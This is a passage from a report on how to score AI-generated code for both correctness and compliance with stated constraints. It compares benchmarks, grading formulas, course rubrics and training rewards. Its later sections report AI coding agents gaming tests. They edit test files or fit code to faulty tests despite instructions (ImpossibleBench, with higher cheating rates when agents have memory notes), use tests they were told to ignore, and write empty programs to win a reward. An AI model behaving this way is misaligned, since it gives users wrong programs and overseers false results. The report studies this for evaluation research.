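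Much of the gap between this result and MultiCodeIF's much lower one for data structures comes from the studies testing different models. GPT-4o, which both studies tested, followed 65% of the structural instructions in Python and 54.5% of MultiCodeIF's data structure constraints. Mehralian and colleagues used a model judge for many of their instructions, which agreed with people in 26 of 30 test cases. They give no combined figure for compliance and correctness.

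### Why failures grow with the number of constraints

Claude 4 Opus's strict compliance fell from 88.8% with one instruction to 46.8% with five, but it still followed 85.6% of the individual instructions when given five. If failures were independent, it would follow all five with probability 0.856⁵, or 46%, almost exactly the observed rate. For GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench, the same calculation gives 39%, close to its actual 41%. Most of the decline therefore comes from having more chances to fail, rather than from getting worse at following each instruction.

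When constraints depend on each other, failures cluster in the same answers. On MultiCodeIF's data structure tasks, GPT-4o's strict compliance fell from 54.5% with one constraint to 18.8% with four. With four constraints, it satisfied 42.4% of the individual constraints, so if failures were independent, only about 3% of the answers would have complied fully. The likely reason is that a program that doesn't use the required stack can't use the required stack operations either.

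Strict rates are hard to compare across benchmarks with different numbers of constraints. A model that satisfies 90% of its constraints would have a strict rate of 81% on tasks with two independent constraints and 35% on tasks with ten.

### Instructions given before or after the code

Developers often add instructions after seeing a first version of the code. To imitate this, Zhong and colleagues had each model solve the task first, then gave it the five instructions one at a time and graded only the final code. Average strict compliance was 3 to 4.5 percentage points higher on BigCodeBench tasks, and about 8 points higher on LiveCodeBench tasks, than when everything was in one prompt.

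The extra compliance came with more broken code, since each edit is another chance to break code that works. On BigCodeBench, pass@1 fell by 9.3% on average after five edits, compared with 5.8% when everything was in one prompt. Claude 4 Opus was an exception on the LiveCodeBench tasks, where its pass@1 fell by only 2.3% after five edits but by 9.0% with a single prompt.

Later edits also seem to undo earlier instructions. After five edits on BigCodeBench tasks, DeepSeek V3 complied with the last instruction in 75.6% of cases and with the first in 61.7%. When the instructions came together in a single prompt, models tended to follow the first one best. A grader checking code from a long exchange should therefore recheck the early constraints at the end.

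Mehralian and colleagues found a larger benefit from giving the instruction after the code is written. The median improvement across their ten models was about 18 percentage points in Python, 15 in Java and 24 in JavaScript. Their follow-up prompt contains existing code and one instruction, so the model has only one thing to change.

Telling a model which constraint it broke helps too. MultiCodeIF gave models this feedback for up to four rounds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rose from 63.0% to 83.4%. SWE-IF's editing results suggest that such repairs would have broken some working programs, but MultiCodeIF could not detect this. The feedback should come from a separate checker, because Tang found models' own assessments of their compliance unreliable.

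### Banned techniques

None of these benchmarks focuses on bans like the one in the duplicate task. Most of MultiCodeIF's data structure constraints, for example, require something instead of forbidding it. The closest test is denial prompting, from an older study by Lu and colleagues (2024). GPT-4 solves a problem repeatedly, and after each solution it is banned from using one of the techniques it has just used. On the duplicate task, a model might first write B and be banned from using sets, then write A and also be banned from sorting, then write C and also be banned from using `for` loops.

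They applied this to 199 problems from the contest site Codeforces, all at its easiest level because well-known open models did little better than chance on harder ones. All 199 problems could have one ban, but only 97 reached five, because the process could run out of new techniques to forbid. Lu and colleagues then gave the problems and bans to the models under test and calculated

convergent score = share of answers that pass every test and use no banned technique

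This score counts the answers that are both correct and compliant. Subtracting it from the pass rate for the same answers would give the share of all answers that work but break a ban. On its own, the score does not distinguish B from D. In one published example, GPT-4 was correct and compliant only when there were no bans.

In a pilot test, GPT-4 found 94% of the techniques that a human programmer identified, so some banned ones probably went unnoticed. Some bans are also much stranger than a teacher would set. *CreativityPrism* (2025), which reuses the dataset, includes a problem that adds bans one at a time, first on `for` loops, then `if` statements, then `while` loops. A model's success under such bans is weak evidence of whether it would respect an ordinary ban on sets.

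A newer benchmark, *CreativeBench* (2026), chooses its bans less randomly. It has a model rank the techniques in a solution by how critical they are, then write six or seven cumulative constraints that block them while keeping the task solvable. The instructions also tell the model to avoid constraints with trivial workarounds and to suggest how to verify each constraint. This should produce bans closer to those in real exercises, where the author usually wants to rule out a particular approach.

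### Coding agents and newer models

Coding agents have to follow instructions from several places, including the user's request, the project's policy files and the descriptions of their tools. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 217 tasks in software projects, with an average of 32.7 yes-or-no checks per task. Three model judges decided whether the agent had passed each check that applied.

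Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, did best. It passed 85.6% of the checks but complied fully on only 28.1% of the tasks. The other models passed between 80% and 84% of the checks and complied fully on 10% to 18% of the tasks.

If Claude Opus 4.5 had failed checks independently at its overall rate, its strict compliance would drop to 28% after about eight checks. Most tasks have far more checks than that, so its violations must have clustered in particular tasks. In a smaller experiment on tasks with some failed checks, telling the agents which checks they had failed again helped, raising strict compliance from 38.4% to 45.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 21.4% to 38.2% for ChatGLM-4.6. Both of the benchmark's main scores measure compliance, so they can't show how often an agent completed the task while breaking a rule.

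Instruction following generally got worse in longer sessions, although Claude Opus 4.5 held up well. *MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested this more directly, with 100 projects that an agent builds over about seven rounds of requests, averaging 13 constraints per round. Some requests replace earlier constraints. Scripts check simple constraints such as required keywords, and an agent judges the more complicated ones. Another judge checks the finished project's functions and can try them in a browser.

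The best of the 11 models, GLM-5.2, still broke about 20% of the constraints. It comes from Zhipu AI, where several of the authors work. Most models followed every constraint in fewer than 10% of the rounds, and almost none did so in the later rounds. Wen and colleagues also found that following every constraint was significantly harder than producing a project in which every function worked.

The types of failure fit the earlier results. Agents did well on isolated constraints such as file encoding and location, but had more trouble with exact quantities, consistency across a project and the order of steps. They followed rules in a project's policy file better than rules in the user's messages, and handled new constraints better than changes to old ones. A grader should check especially closely whether the agent is still following a withdrawn constraint.

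These sessions are much more demanding than the duplicate task, which has only two constraints. The nearest figures for a task of that size are SWE-IF's results with two instructions. With both instructions in one prompt, Claude 4 Opus had the best strict compliance on BigCodeBench tasks, at 76.3%, and GPT-5 had the best on LiveCodeBench tasks, at 68.5%. When the instructions arrived one at a time, the best rates were 77.1% on BigCodeBench, by Kimi K2, and 74.5% on LiveCodeBench, by GPT-5. All three models date from 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 probably do better, but there seem to be no published results for them on any of these benchmarks.

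## Combining correctness and compliance into a grade

In the duplicate task, answer A passes every check, B uses a set, C is too slow, and D gives a wrong output on [1, 2, 2]. The points each answer earns still depend on the scoring formula, and B can tie with A under one formula and finish below D under another.

### Five scoring formulas

Let f be 1 if an answer passes every test and 0 otherwise, and let c be the fraction of the task's constraints it satisfies. The duplicate task has two constraints, so c is 1 for A and D, and 1/2 for B and C. In the weighted score, w is the share of the grade that depends on compliance. In the deduction formula, v is the number of broken constraints and d is the penalty for each one.

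| Method | Formula | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate scores | f and c | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.5 | 1 and 0.5 | 0 and 1 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 if f = 1 and c = 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted, w = 0.4 | (1 − w)·f + w·c | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Weighted, w = 0.7 | (1 − w)·f + w·c | 1 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| Deduction, d = 0.3 | f − d·v, but never below 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

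Under the weighted score, B gets 1 − w/2 and D gets w. They tie at w = 2/3, so a teacher who sets w at 0.7 to show that compliance matters would rank D, which gives wrong answers, above B, which always gives right ones.

The weighted score has another flaw, whatever the weight. A function that always returns False satisfies both constraints, so it gets w, the same as D. The score f·(1 − w + w·c) fixes this by multiplying. B still gets 1 − w/2, but D and the function that always returns False get 0. On this task, that is the same as deducting w/2 for each broken constraint.

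The number of constraints also affects the penalty, because breaking one of m equally weighted constraints lowers the grade by w/m. With seven constraints and w = 0.4, B would lose less than 6 points out of 100 for using a set. Adding a few trivial style rules to a task therefore reduces the penalty for breaking its most important ban, unless the grader gives serious breaches more weight, for example by using the rubric's severity levels.

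Giving credit for individual tests can also reverse the order of B and D. Suppose f is the fraction of tests passed, and D passes nine out of ten. At w = 0.4, D gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94 and beats B's 0.8. D wins at that weight whenever it passes more than two-thirds of the tests, which is likely because its bug appears only in unusual lists. A grader should decide whether to give credit for individual tests before choosing a weight.

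### A joint score for 14 models

CIFE, the benchmark that Gunnu and colleagues published in December 2025, shows how much the choice of score matters. Its 1,000 Python tasks come from four existing collections, including people's conversations with ChatGPT and exercises that use several libraries. GPT-4o-mini picked out the constraints already in each task, added more to reach an average of about seven, and then filtered them with some human help. Many of the constraints are therefore a model's idea of what a developer might ask for, although human experts rated a sample 4.92 out of 5 for relevance.

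The researchers calculated strict compliance, partial compliance and a joint score called C2A, for code correctness and constraint adherence. C2A is the share of answers that are completely correct and satisfy every constraint. Dividing it by strict compliance gives the share of fully compliant answers that were also correct, shown in the last column of the table.

| Model | Strict | Partial | Joint | Compliant answers that were correct |
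|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 84.0% | 96.7% | 72.0% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 92.4% | 47.9% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.8% | 91.4% | 31.0% | 49% |
| Phi-4 | 63.7% | 91.5% | 38.2% | 60% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 60.7% | 90.8% | 35.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.6% | 90.4% | 30.5% | 52% |
| Granite-3.3-8B, reasoning | 44.9% | 84.4% | 20.0% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.9% | 83.2% | 16.6% | 40% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 41.2% | 82.8% | 17.0% | 41% |
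| Granite-3.3-8B | 39.3% | 82.4% | 15.2% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 35.8% | 79.4% | 17.2% | 48% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 30.9% | 80.1% | 11.7% | 38% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.5% | 65.8% | 5.2% | 24% |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 17.7% | 69.1% | 5.5% | 31% |

The paper's abstract reports strict compliance of 39% to 66% for strong models, a range that leaves out o3-mini's 84%. These models are all well behind today's best, so the table is more useful for comparing the scores than for choosing a model.

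Qwen3-8B scores higher than Mistral-Small on strict compliance (63.8% to 60.7%) but lower on the joint score (31.0% to 35.5%). Of Qwen3-8B's 638 fully compliant answers, 328 were not completely correct, compared with 252 of Mistral-Small's 607. Ranking the models by strict compliance alone credits Qwen3-8B for producing more answers like D.

Its 3.1-point lead on strict compliance could be luck. If the two sets of results were independent samples, that gap would be about 1.4 standard errors, which often happens by chance, and the gap in the joint score would be about 2.1. DeepSeek-Coder-33B moves further, from eleventh on strict compliance to eighth on the joint score, though it beats the next two models by less than a point.

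The joint score also depends on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on correctness, since nobody ran tests. Gunnu and colleagues report this judge's agreement with people only for constraints (a kappa of 0.83), not for correctness. If GPT-4o-mini wrongly rejected many correct programs, as the judges in Jin and Chen's experiments did, the joint scores are too low, and the error may be larger for some models than for others.

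To grade correctness, Gunnu and colleagues ask the judge whether the code "correctly follows the provided instruction". If that instruction included the constraints, an answer that misses one could be marked "incorrect" as well as noncompliant. This wouldn't change which answers are eligible for the joint score, since those must satisfy every constraint, but it could make the judge stricter about the eligible answers too.

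Like most benchmarks, CIFE also doesn't show how many correct answers broke a constraint, because the paper gives no separate rate for correctness.

### How all-or-nothing scores shrink

An answer that has a 90% chance of satisfying each of five independent constraints has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of satisfying them all. If it also has an independent 80% chance of passing the tests, its chance of getting any credit is 47%.

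Multiplying the success rates for each constraint exaggerates differences between models. Raising each rate from 90% to 95% raises the chance of satisfying all five constraints from 59% to 77%. This helps a benchmark separate models that are all fairly good, but a reader who sees only 59% and 77% might think one model follows instructions far better than the other.

Failures cluster in the same tasks, so strict compliance is a little higher than it would be if constraints failed independently. With seven independent constraints per task, Qwen3-8B's partial compliance of 91.4% would give a strict rate of about 53%, but the actual rate was 63.8%.

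All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the effect of checking mistakes. If a checker wrongly reports a violation 2% of the time and a task has five constraints, about 10% of fully compliant answers would get at least one false alarm and lose all credit. Under a weighted score with w = 0.4, the same mistakes would lower the average grade by less than one point out of 100. Having a person confirm each violation therefore matters most under all-or-nothing scoring.

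### What courses deduct

University courses vary widely in how many points they deduct for using a banned construct. East Carolina University's *Design Requirements*, from a 2016 course, specifies a deduction of 1 to 15 points for using C++'s Standard Template Library, a collection of ready-made lists, sets and other containers. The stated reason is that students are there to learn how to create data structures as well as how to use them.

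The same document lists a deduction of 1 to 100 points for not following an assignment's design. If an assignment required students to find duplicates by sorting, a grader could penalize an answer like B either for using a banned library, which would lose it at most 15 points, or for not following the design, which could lose it all 100. Wide ranges let graders take the seriousness of a breach into account, but two graders could easily give the same program very different marks.

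The rules for *CMSC 341*, a C++ course at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, set fixed deductions. A student loses 30 points for including an unauthorized library, which is about what passing the course's tests earns (30% to 40% of the grade). Any use of lambda functions (small unnamed functions) also loses 30 points. According to the course, a program that simply "works" won't get full marks, and a slow function with the right outputs will score poorly, so C would do badly too.

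Some of UMBC's other deductions apply to every use of a construct. A student loses 20 points for each range-based `for` loop and 20 for each use of `auto`, which makes the compiler work out a variable's type. Read literally, these rules deduct 40 points for the common line `for (auto x : nums)`, more than for an unauthorized library, and 120 points for three such lines. Capping the total, or deducting only once for each kind of violation, would keep a habit of style from being penalized more than a library that does the student's work.

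Fixed deductions make it easier to treat students equally. If a student requests a regrade because 10 points seems too much for a mistake, UMBC rejects the request, since everyone who made that mistake lost the same 10 points.

Other courses use more than one scale. The University of Chicago's *Rubric for Programming Assignments* gives one score for completeness, based entirely on automated tests, and another for code quality, each with four levels from Exemplary to Ungradable. C could get the top completeness score if the tests used short lists, but lose marks for code quality, which covers inefficiency. A program that merely recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs gets Ungradable for code quality, however many tests it passes.

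The University of Washington's *Programming Assignment Rubric* separates behavior from concepts and puts the assignment's own implementation requirements under concepts. An Excellent mark for concepts requires meeting all of these requirements, and a Satisfactory mark requires meeting all the key ones. The course's creative project gets a single mark, and both Excellent and Satisfactory also require that the student use no forbidden features. One forbidden feature therefore caps an otherwise excellent project at "Not yet".

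### "Must use" clauses on the AP exam

The Advanced Placement exam makes particular points depend on following a constraint. College Board's *AP Computer Science A Free-Response Questions* (2026) requires students to use a provided method, `isAvailable`, appropriately to receive full credit for part of a question. Under the general instructions, students who write a lot of code to do what a provided method already does also won't get full credit.

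The scoring guidelines in College Board's 2025 course description show how ignoring such a clause lowers a student's score. In a seven-point sample question, students "must use" the method `getNextWord` and build a message from the words it returns. One point is for calling the method. Another is for building the message correctly from those words, and because this is an algorithm point, graders withhold it when a required piece is missing. A student who never calls the method therefore loses at least two of the seven points, or 29%.

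That answer isn't much like B, because the exam doesn't show how `getNextWord` chooses its words, so nobody could produce the right message without calling it. College Board's *AP Computer Science A Free-Response Questions* (2025) has a better comparison. Students write a method called `walkDogs` and then "must use" it to calculate a dog walker's pay over several hours. A student could instead copy the body of `walkDogs` into the second method and get every payment right.

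College Board's *AP Computer Science A Scoring Guidelines* (2024) penalize the same shortcut in an earlier question, where one method simulates a day at a bird feeder and a second simulates many days. A student who never calls the first method from the second loses one of nine points. The descriptions of two other points also mention the call, so a strict grader might withhold those too, although the rules for one of them allow the point even if the student calls the method incorrectly. A working answer that copies the code could therefore keep as much as 89% of the marks.

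In 2024, the College Board had a separate list of one-point penalties for faults such as damaging the caller's data. Graders could apply each penalty only once per question and could take off no more than three points in total. The 2025 guidelines have no such list, and graders withhold algorithm points instead.

### Does B deserve any credit?

The best argument for giving B no credit is that it solves a different task. Suppose a teacher asks for a function that sorts a list without calling a built-in sort, and a student submits `return sorted(nums)`. The code passes every test, but the student hasn't written a sorting algorithm, which was the point of the exercise. East Carolina bans ready-made containers for a similar reason.

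The argument is much weaker when the constraint is incidental. If a task requires a comment on every function and a long, working program is missing one comment, hardly anyone would say that the programmer solved a different task. Treating the comment as mandatory doesn't require all-or-nothing scoring, because a team can refuse to merge the program until the programmer adds it and still consider the work nearly finished.

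Partial credit also preserves information. All-or-nothing scoring gives zero to B, D and an empty file, although B always gives the right answer and D usually does. A teacher who saw only the zeros couldn't tell which students understood the problem.

A defender can answer that publishing f and c separately shows exactly how B differs from D without passing either. This seems right wherever people can read both numbers. But when someone has to combine them into a single course grade, leaderboard rank or training reward, partial credit is the only way to keep some of the distinction.

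People also defend partial credit because it reflects how useful an answer is. Someone who only wants to know whether a list has duplicates can use B as it is. D needs only one character changed, but someone has to find the bug first, possibly after it has caused damage. But if the ban exists because the target platform has no sets, B is useless there. Usefulness therefore supports partial credit only if the grader knows that the code's users don't depend on the constraint.

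For coursework, the better principle is that a student shouldn't earn points for results that come from the banned construct. In the sorting exercise, B could earn something for a correct function header and for handling the empty list, but not for finding the duplicates. In a project where the ban on sets is only a matter of taste, B could keep most of its marks. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter standard to secure code, counting a program as a success only if it passes all the tests and an automatic detector finds no defects. This is sensible when one security hole can make working code dangerous.

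### When breaking a constraint pays

With a fixed deduction, some students may choose to break the constraint and accept the lower score. Suppose a student is sure that B would work and estimates that an attempt without sets would pass the tests with probability q. If a failed attempt gets no credit for correctness, the student's best choice depends on the scoring method.

| Scoring method | Score for B | Expected score for a compliant attempt | Complying pays if |
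|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1 | q | never |
| Deduction of 15 points | 0.85 | q | q is above 85% |
| Deduction of 30 points | 0.70 | q | q is above 70% |
| Weighted, w = 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.4 + 0.6q | q is above 67% |
| Weighted, w = 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.7 + 0.3q | always |
| All-or-nothing | 0 | q | q is above 0 |

East Carolina deducts at most 15 points for using a banned library, so a student who cared only about the grade would use one unless they were more than 85% sure of succeeding without it. The students who most need the practice are usually the least confident, so they have the strongest reason to use the library. Using it also saves time, a further incentive that the 85% figure doesn't include.

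Raising the deduction can deter deliberate violations, but it also punishes people who break a constraint by accident. Giving more credit to compliant attempts that fail has a similar deterrent effect. If such an attempt typically earned 50 points out of 100, a 30-point deduction would deter anyone who thought they had more than a 40% chance of succeeding within the constraint, instead of 70%. Teachers who want students to respect a ban therefore have a good reason to mark answers like D generously.

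Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If graders notice a banned library only half the time, a 30-point deduction lowers a violator's grade by 15 points on average. But most students want to learn the material or think they should follow the instructions, so far fewer will break a rule than the table implies. Those motives don't apply to a language model in training if the score is its only feedback.

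### Scores as training rewards

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring answers more likely), finds that methods for code generation use the same reward, functional correctness. It also recommends basing rewards on the results of running the code wherever possible.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same problem and compares each reward with the average for the group:

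advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If a model produced A, B, C and D as one group, the advantages would be as follows.

| Reward | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Weighted, w = 0.4 | +1.15 | +0.23 | +0.23 | −1.61 |
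| Weighted, w = 0.7 | +1.71 | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.34 |
| Deduction, d = 0.3 | +1.09 | +0.27 | +0.27 | −1.63 |
| All-or-nothing | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With a tests-only reward, training encourages B exactly as much as A. A modest penalty may not change this. The weighted score discourages B only if B's reward falls below the group mean, which is always 0.75 here, and that requires w to be more than one half. The result also depends on the other answers in the group. If the group contained only copies of A and B, any penalty would discourage B.

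If every answer in the group is like B, all the rewards are equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem under any of these formulas. A model that strongly tends to use sets may therefore need examples of compliant code before it can learn much from the reward. Yang and colleagues' gains from training on correct, compliant examples are consistent with this.

All-or-nothing rewards are more likely than partial credit to leave the model with nothing to learn from, because they can give every answer zero. Even so, the evidence for partial credit is poor, at least for tests. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three models of up to 7 billion parameters, rewarding some runs only for passing every test and others for the fraction of tests passed. They used 16 answers per problem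 and kept the other settings the same.

Partial credit gave the models more varied feedback. Among groups in which the rewards differed, 47.2% of answers had a score strictly between 0 and 1. In the main experiment, partial credit helped early in training, but the advantage faded. The final pass@1 was 40.9% with partial credit and 40.6% without. For Qwen3-4B, it was lower with partial credit, at 44.2% against 46.4%. In all four combinations of model and training method, partial credit lowered the chance that at least one of 16 answers would pass, by about two percentage points.

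Li and colleagues explain this by arguing that the fraction of tests passed is a bad measure of how close a program is to being right. Slow brute-force code can pass most tests, while a nearly correct program can fail them all. In the duplicate task, answer C might pass nine tests out of ten if only one test used a long list. A copy of answer A with `True` and `False` swapped would fail every test, even though its method is right and the mistake is easy to fix, so partial credit would push the model toward C.

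Their experiments had no separate constraints, so they don't show whether partial credit for compliance would fail in the same way. The two cases differ in at least one respect, because satisfying one of two independent constraints is a step toward satisfying both, while passing nine tests with the wrong algorithm may not be a step toward passing the tenth.

Rewarding compliance by itself goes wrong quickly. Yao and colleagues first tried rewarding a model only for code in which their detector found no defects, and the model learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments. They then used a weighted sum:

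reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · fraction of tests passed

Here quality is 1 if the detector finds no security or maintainability defects and 0 otherwise, and α sets its share of the reward. Code that doesn't run gets −1. On a set of database tasks, models trained this way beat every alternative tested on correctness, security and both together, at all three model sizes. On a broader set of security tasks, the smallest model did slightly better with ordinary training on safe examples than with this method. The detector checks for general defects, not breaches of the prompt's instructions, but the results show that adding an automatic code check to the reward doesn't have to reduce correctness.

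Weighted sums still have the flaw that gives D its points. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026), rewards for correct format and syntax rose fast and leveled off early, while the reward for passing tests stayed low and erratic. The total could therefore rise without the code becoming more correct. Many stated constraints are as easy to satisfy as a format rule, so a reward that weights them heavily could have the same problem.

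Multiplying the two parts avoids this. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding and multiplying for a reward that favors short answers. If the length bonus is added to the task reward, a model can raise its total by writing shorter answers even when it isn't solving the task. If the bonus is multiplied by the task reward, brevity counts for little until the answers are good. The same algebra applies to a compliance reward such as f·(1 − w + w·c). However, a model that can't yet solve a problem gets no credit for following the constraints.

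A single total can also hide differences between answers. At w = 2/3, B and D have the same weighted score, so GRPO treats them alike even though one needs to drop its set and the other needs to fix a bug. *GDPO* (2026) introduces a method that compares each kind of reward separately within the group before adding the results, which distinguishes more of these combinations. In a tool-use experiment, it improved both the format and correctness of answers more than GRPO did.

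None of these experiments trains the same model with and without a reward for compliance on tasks with stated constraints, so they can't show how much rule-breaking comes from rewarding models only for passing tests. Adding a compliance check to the reward favors A over B, but the model also learns from the check's mistakes. If the check for sets misses `dict.fromkeys`, an answer that uses it earns the full reward, and training will make such answers more common. After training, developers should therefore measure compliance with a check that wasn't part of the reward.

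## Tasks whose constraints and tests cannot both be satisfied

Some tasks have no answer that could earn full marks, so a scoring formula can't grade them fairly. A constraint may make the task impossible, two constraints may contradict each other, or the tests may contradict the written task. The tests may also require details the task never states, so that a good answer passes only by luck. A grader who doesn't notice the flaw will blame the programmer for the task author's mistake.

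### A small example of each fault

Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts n different numbers only by comparing them, in O(n) worst-case time. The numbers can arrive in n! orders (n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n), and the function has to rearrange each order differently. One comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. Some lists therefore need at least log₂(n!) comparisons. Three numbers can require three comparisons, because two can distinguish only four of the six orders. A million numbers can require about 18.5 million. Since log₂(n!) grows in proportion to n log n, no function that sorts only by comparisons can meet the O(n) limit for every list.

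Merge sort compares the numbers but exceeds the time limit. Counting sort, which tallies how often each value occurs, takes linear time if the numbers lie in a small range, but it doesn't compare them. Both would pass the unit tests, but all-or-nothing scoring would give both zero because each breaks a constraint.

Two constraints can contradict each other outright, as when a task requires a helper function but forbids any function besides `has_duplicate`. A conflict among three or more constraints can be harder to notice, because any two of them may be compatible. Suppose the duplicate task had no time limit, but the program had to build a sorted list, never change the caller's list, and use only a fixed amount of extra memory. Answer A meets the first two requirements, a heapsort that rearranges the caller's list meets the first and third, and answer C meets the last two. No program can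 meet all three, because a sorted list separate from the caller's takes more memory as n grows.

Constraints that seem to conflict can sometimes both be satisfied. For example, a task might require Python's `sort` method, which reorders the list it is called on, and also forbid changing the caller's list. The programmer can satisfy both constraints by copying the list and sorting the copy. A grader should look for such a solution before declaring that two constraints conflict.

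If the person writing the tests for the original duplicate task mistakenly expects `has_duplicate([1, 2, 3])` to return True, answers A, B and C all fail because they correctly return False. Showing the programmer this test wouldn't help, since no program can satisfy both the test and the task.

Finally, suppose a hidden test calls `has_duplicate(values=[1, 2, 2])`, but the written task doesn't specify a name for the function's input. Answer A names it `nums`, so the call crashes and A is marked incorrect even though it meets every stated requirement. Answer B has the opposite problem, since it passes the tests but breaks the written task. A programmer who could see the test would only need to rename the input to fix A.

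### ImpossibleBench

Contradictory tests can also be useful to a researcher, because an answer that passes them must have broken a rule. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* from 103 hard contest problems in LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. They had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to make two versions of each task. The "one-off" version has one wrong expected value, and the "conflicting" version adds a check that contradicts an existing one, so that the tests can't all pass.

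For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original human fix and on the unchanged project, and discarded any alteration that either could pass. This removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They couldn't do the same for the LiveCodeBench problems because they had no standard solutions for them.

The agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on what had failed. The prompt told them to follow the written specification, stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not modify the tests. The benchmark's cheating rate is the share of tasks that an agent passes, and the ideal score is 0%.

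GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%). The LiveCodeBench agents had no tools, so they couldn't edit a test file, which may explain part of the gap.

The paper treats every pass as a violation of the specification, but an agent can pass by editing the test while leaving the program correct. In one published example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a faulty check in a test file and added a comment explaining why the check was wrong. It broke the ban on modifying tests, but its edit made the test match the task again. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed by editing tests, while OpenAI's models more often wrote code to fit the faulty tests. A grader who judges correctness and compliance separately would mark these differently, since only code written to fit a faulty test gives the user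 a program that does the wrong thing.

The rates also depend on how clearly the prompt states which requirement comes first. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 and o3 each passed the tests more than 85% of the time under the two loosest prompts. Under the strictest prompt, GPT-5 passed 1% of the time and o3 33%. The loosest prompt asked the model to follow the specification "and pass all tests". No answer could do both, so passing under that prompt is weak evidence of disobedience. Passing under the next prompt, which left those words out, is stronger evidence, though that prompt didn't explain what to do about a faulty test either.

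*The Memory Trap* (2026) reports ImpossibleBench results for more recent models, with and without notes the agents had kept from earlier, harmless sessions. The table covers only runs that finished within 300 messages.

| Model | Cheating rate without notes | With notes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 88% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 49% |
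| Claude Fable 5 | 22% | 34% |

The newest models in the table did best, but 22% is still high when every pass breaks a constraint. The effect of the notes also matters for grading, because an agent that a company has used for weeks may behave worse than the same model did in a fresh test.

Some of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of what models learn from rewards for misbehavior, left out 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for example so that it no longer compiled. If GPT-5 was tested on the same 54 broken files in 2025, its cheating rate on the sound one-off tasks could be anywhere from about 72%, if it passed every broken task, to 90%, if it passed none. GPT-5 cheated often in either case, but small differences between models may not hold up.

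### Tests that models can see but must not use

A model can also be given valid tests and told to ignore them. Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five models the 148 hardest tasks in BigCodeBench under five conditions. In three of them, the model saw the task alone, with all its tests, or with about half of them. In the other two, it saw all or half of the tests along with the instruction "You must NOT use them to write your code". Each model wrote five answers per task in each condition.

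| Pass@1 | No tests | All tests | All tests, use banned | Half the tests | Half, use banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 24.3% | 50.7% | 50.0% | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Phi-4 | 23.6% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 42.6% | 39.9% |
| OpenCoder-8B | 17.6% | 37.8% | 38.5% | 29.7% | 31.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 15.5% | 37.2% | 37.8% | 29.1% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 24.4% | 49.2% | 52.4% | 39.5% | 37.8% |
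| Average | 21.1% | 45.9% | 47.1% | 36.4% | 35.3% |

Letting the models see all the tests more than doubled their average pass rate, and banning use of the tests didn't bring it back down. Four of the five models did slightly better with the ban than without it, though differences of a point or two on 148 tasks could easily be luck.

If an answer that ignored the tests would pass about as often as one written without them, at most 21.1% of the answers under the full ban could both comply and pass. The other 26 percentage points, about 55% of the passing answers, must then have benefited from the tests. These models were small even for 2025, so the figure is weak evidence about today's leading models.

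With all the tests visible, Ministral-8B's answers differed from its original ones by an average of 41 added or deleted lines. The ban cut this to 18 but barely changed the pass rate. A grader who looked only at the size of the code changes might have concluded that the model was complying.

Nobody can tell from a single answer whether a programmer followed the instruction not to use the tests, because a passing program looks the same either way. A person who has read a test also can't choose to forget it. The study used BigCodeBench's shorter task descriptions, so some tests may have supplied details that a compliant programmer had no other way to learn. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say they weren't proposing this as a realistic workflow. A task author who doesn't want programmers to use the tests should hide them, because a rubric item that graders can't verify only rewards people who ignore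 it.

In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero but also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and prevented agents from editing the tests, though some still wrote code to fit the faulty tests.

### Tests that reject valid answers

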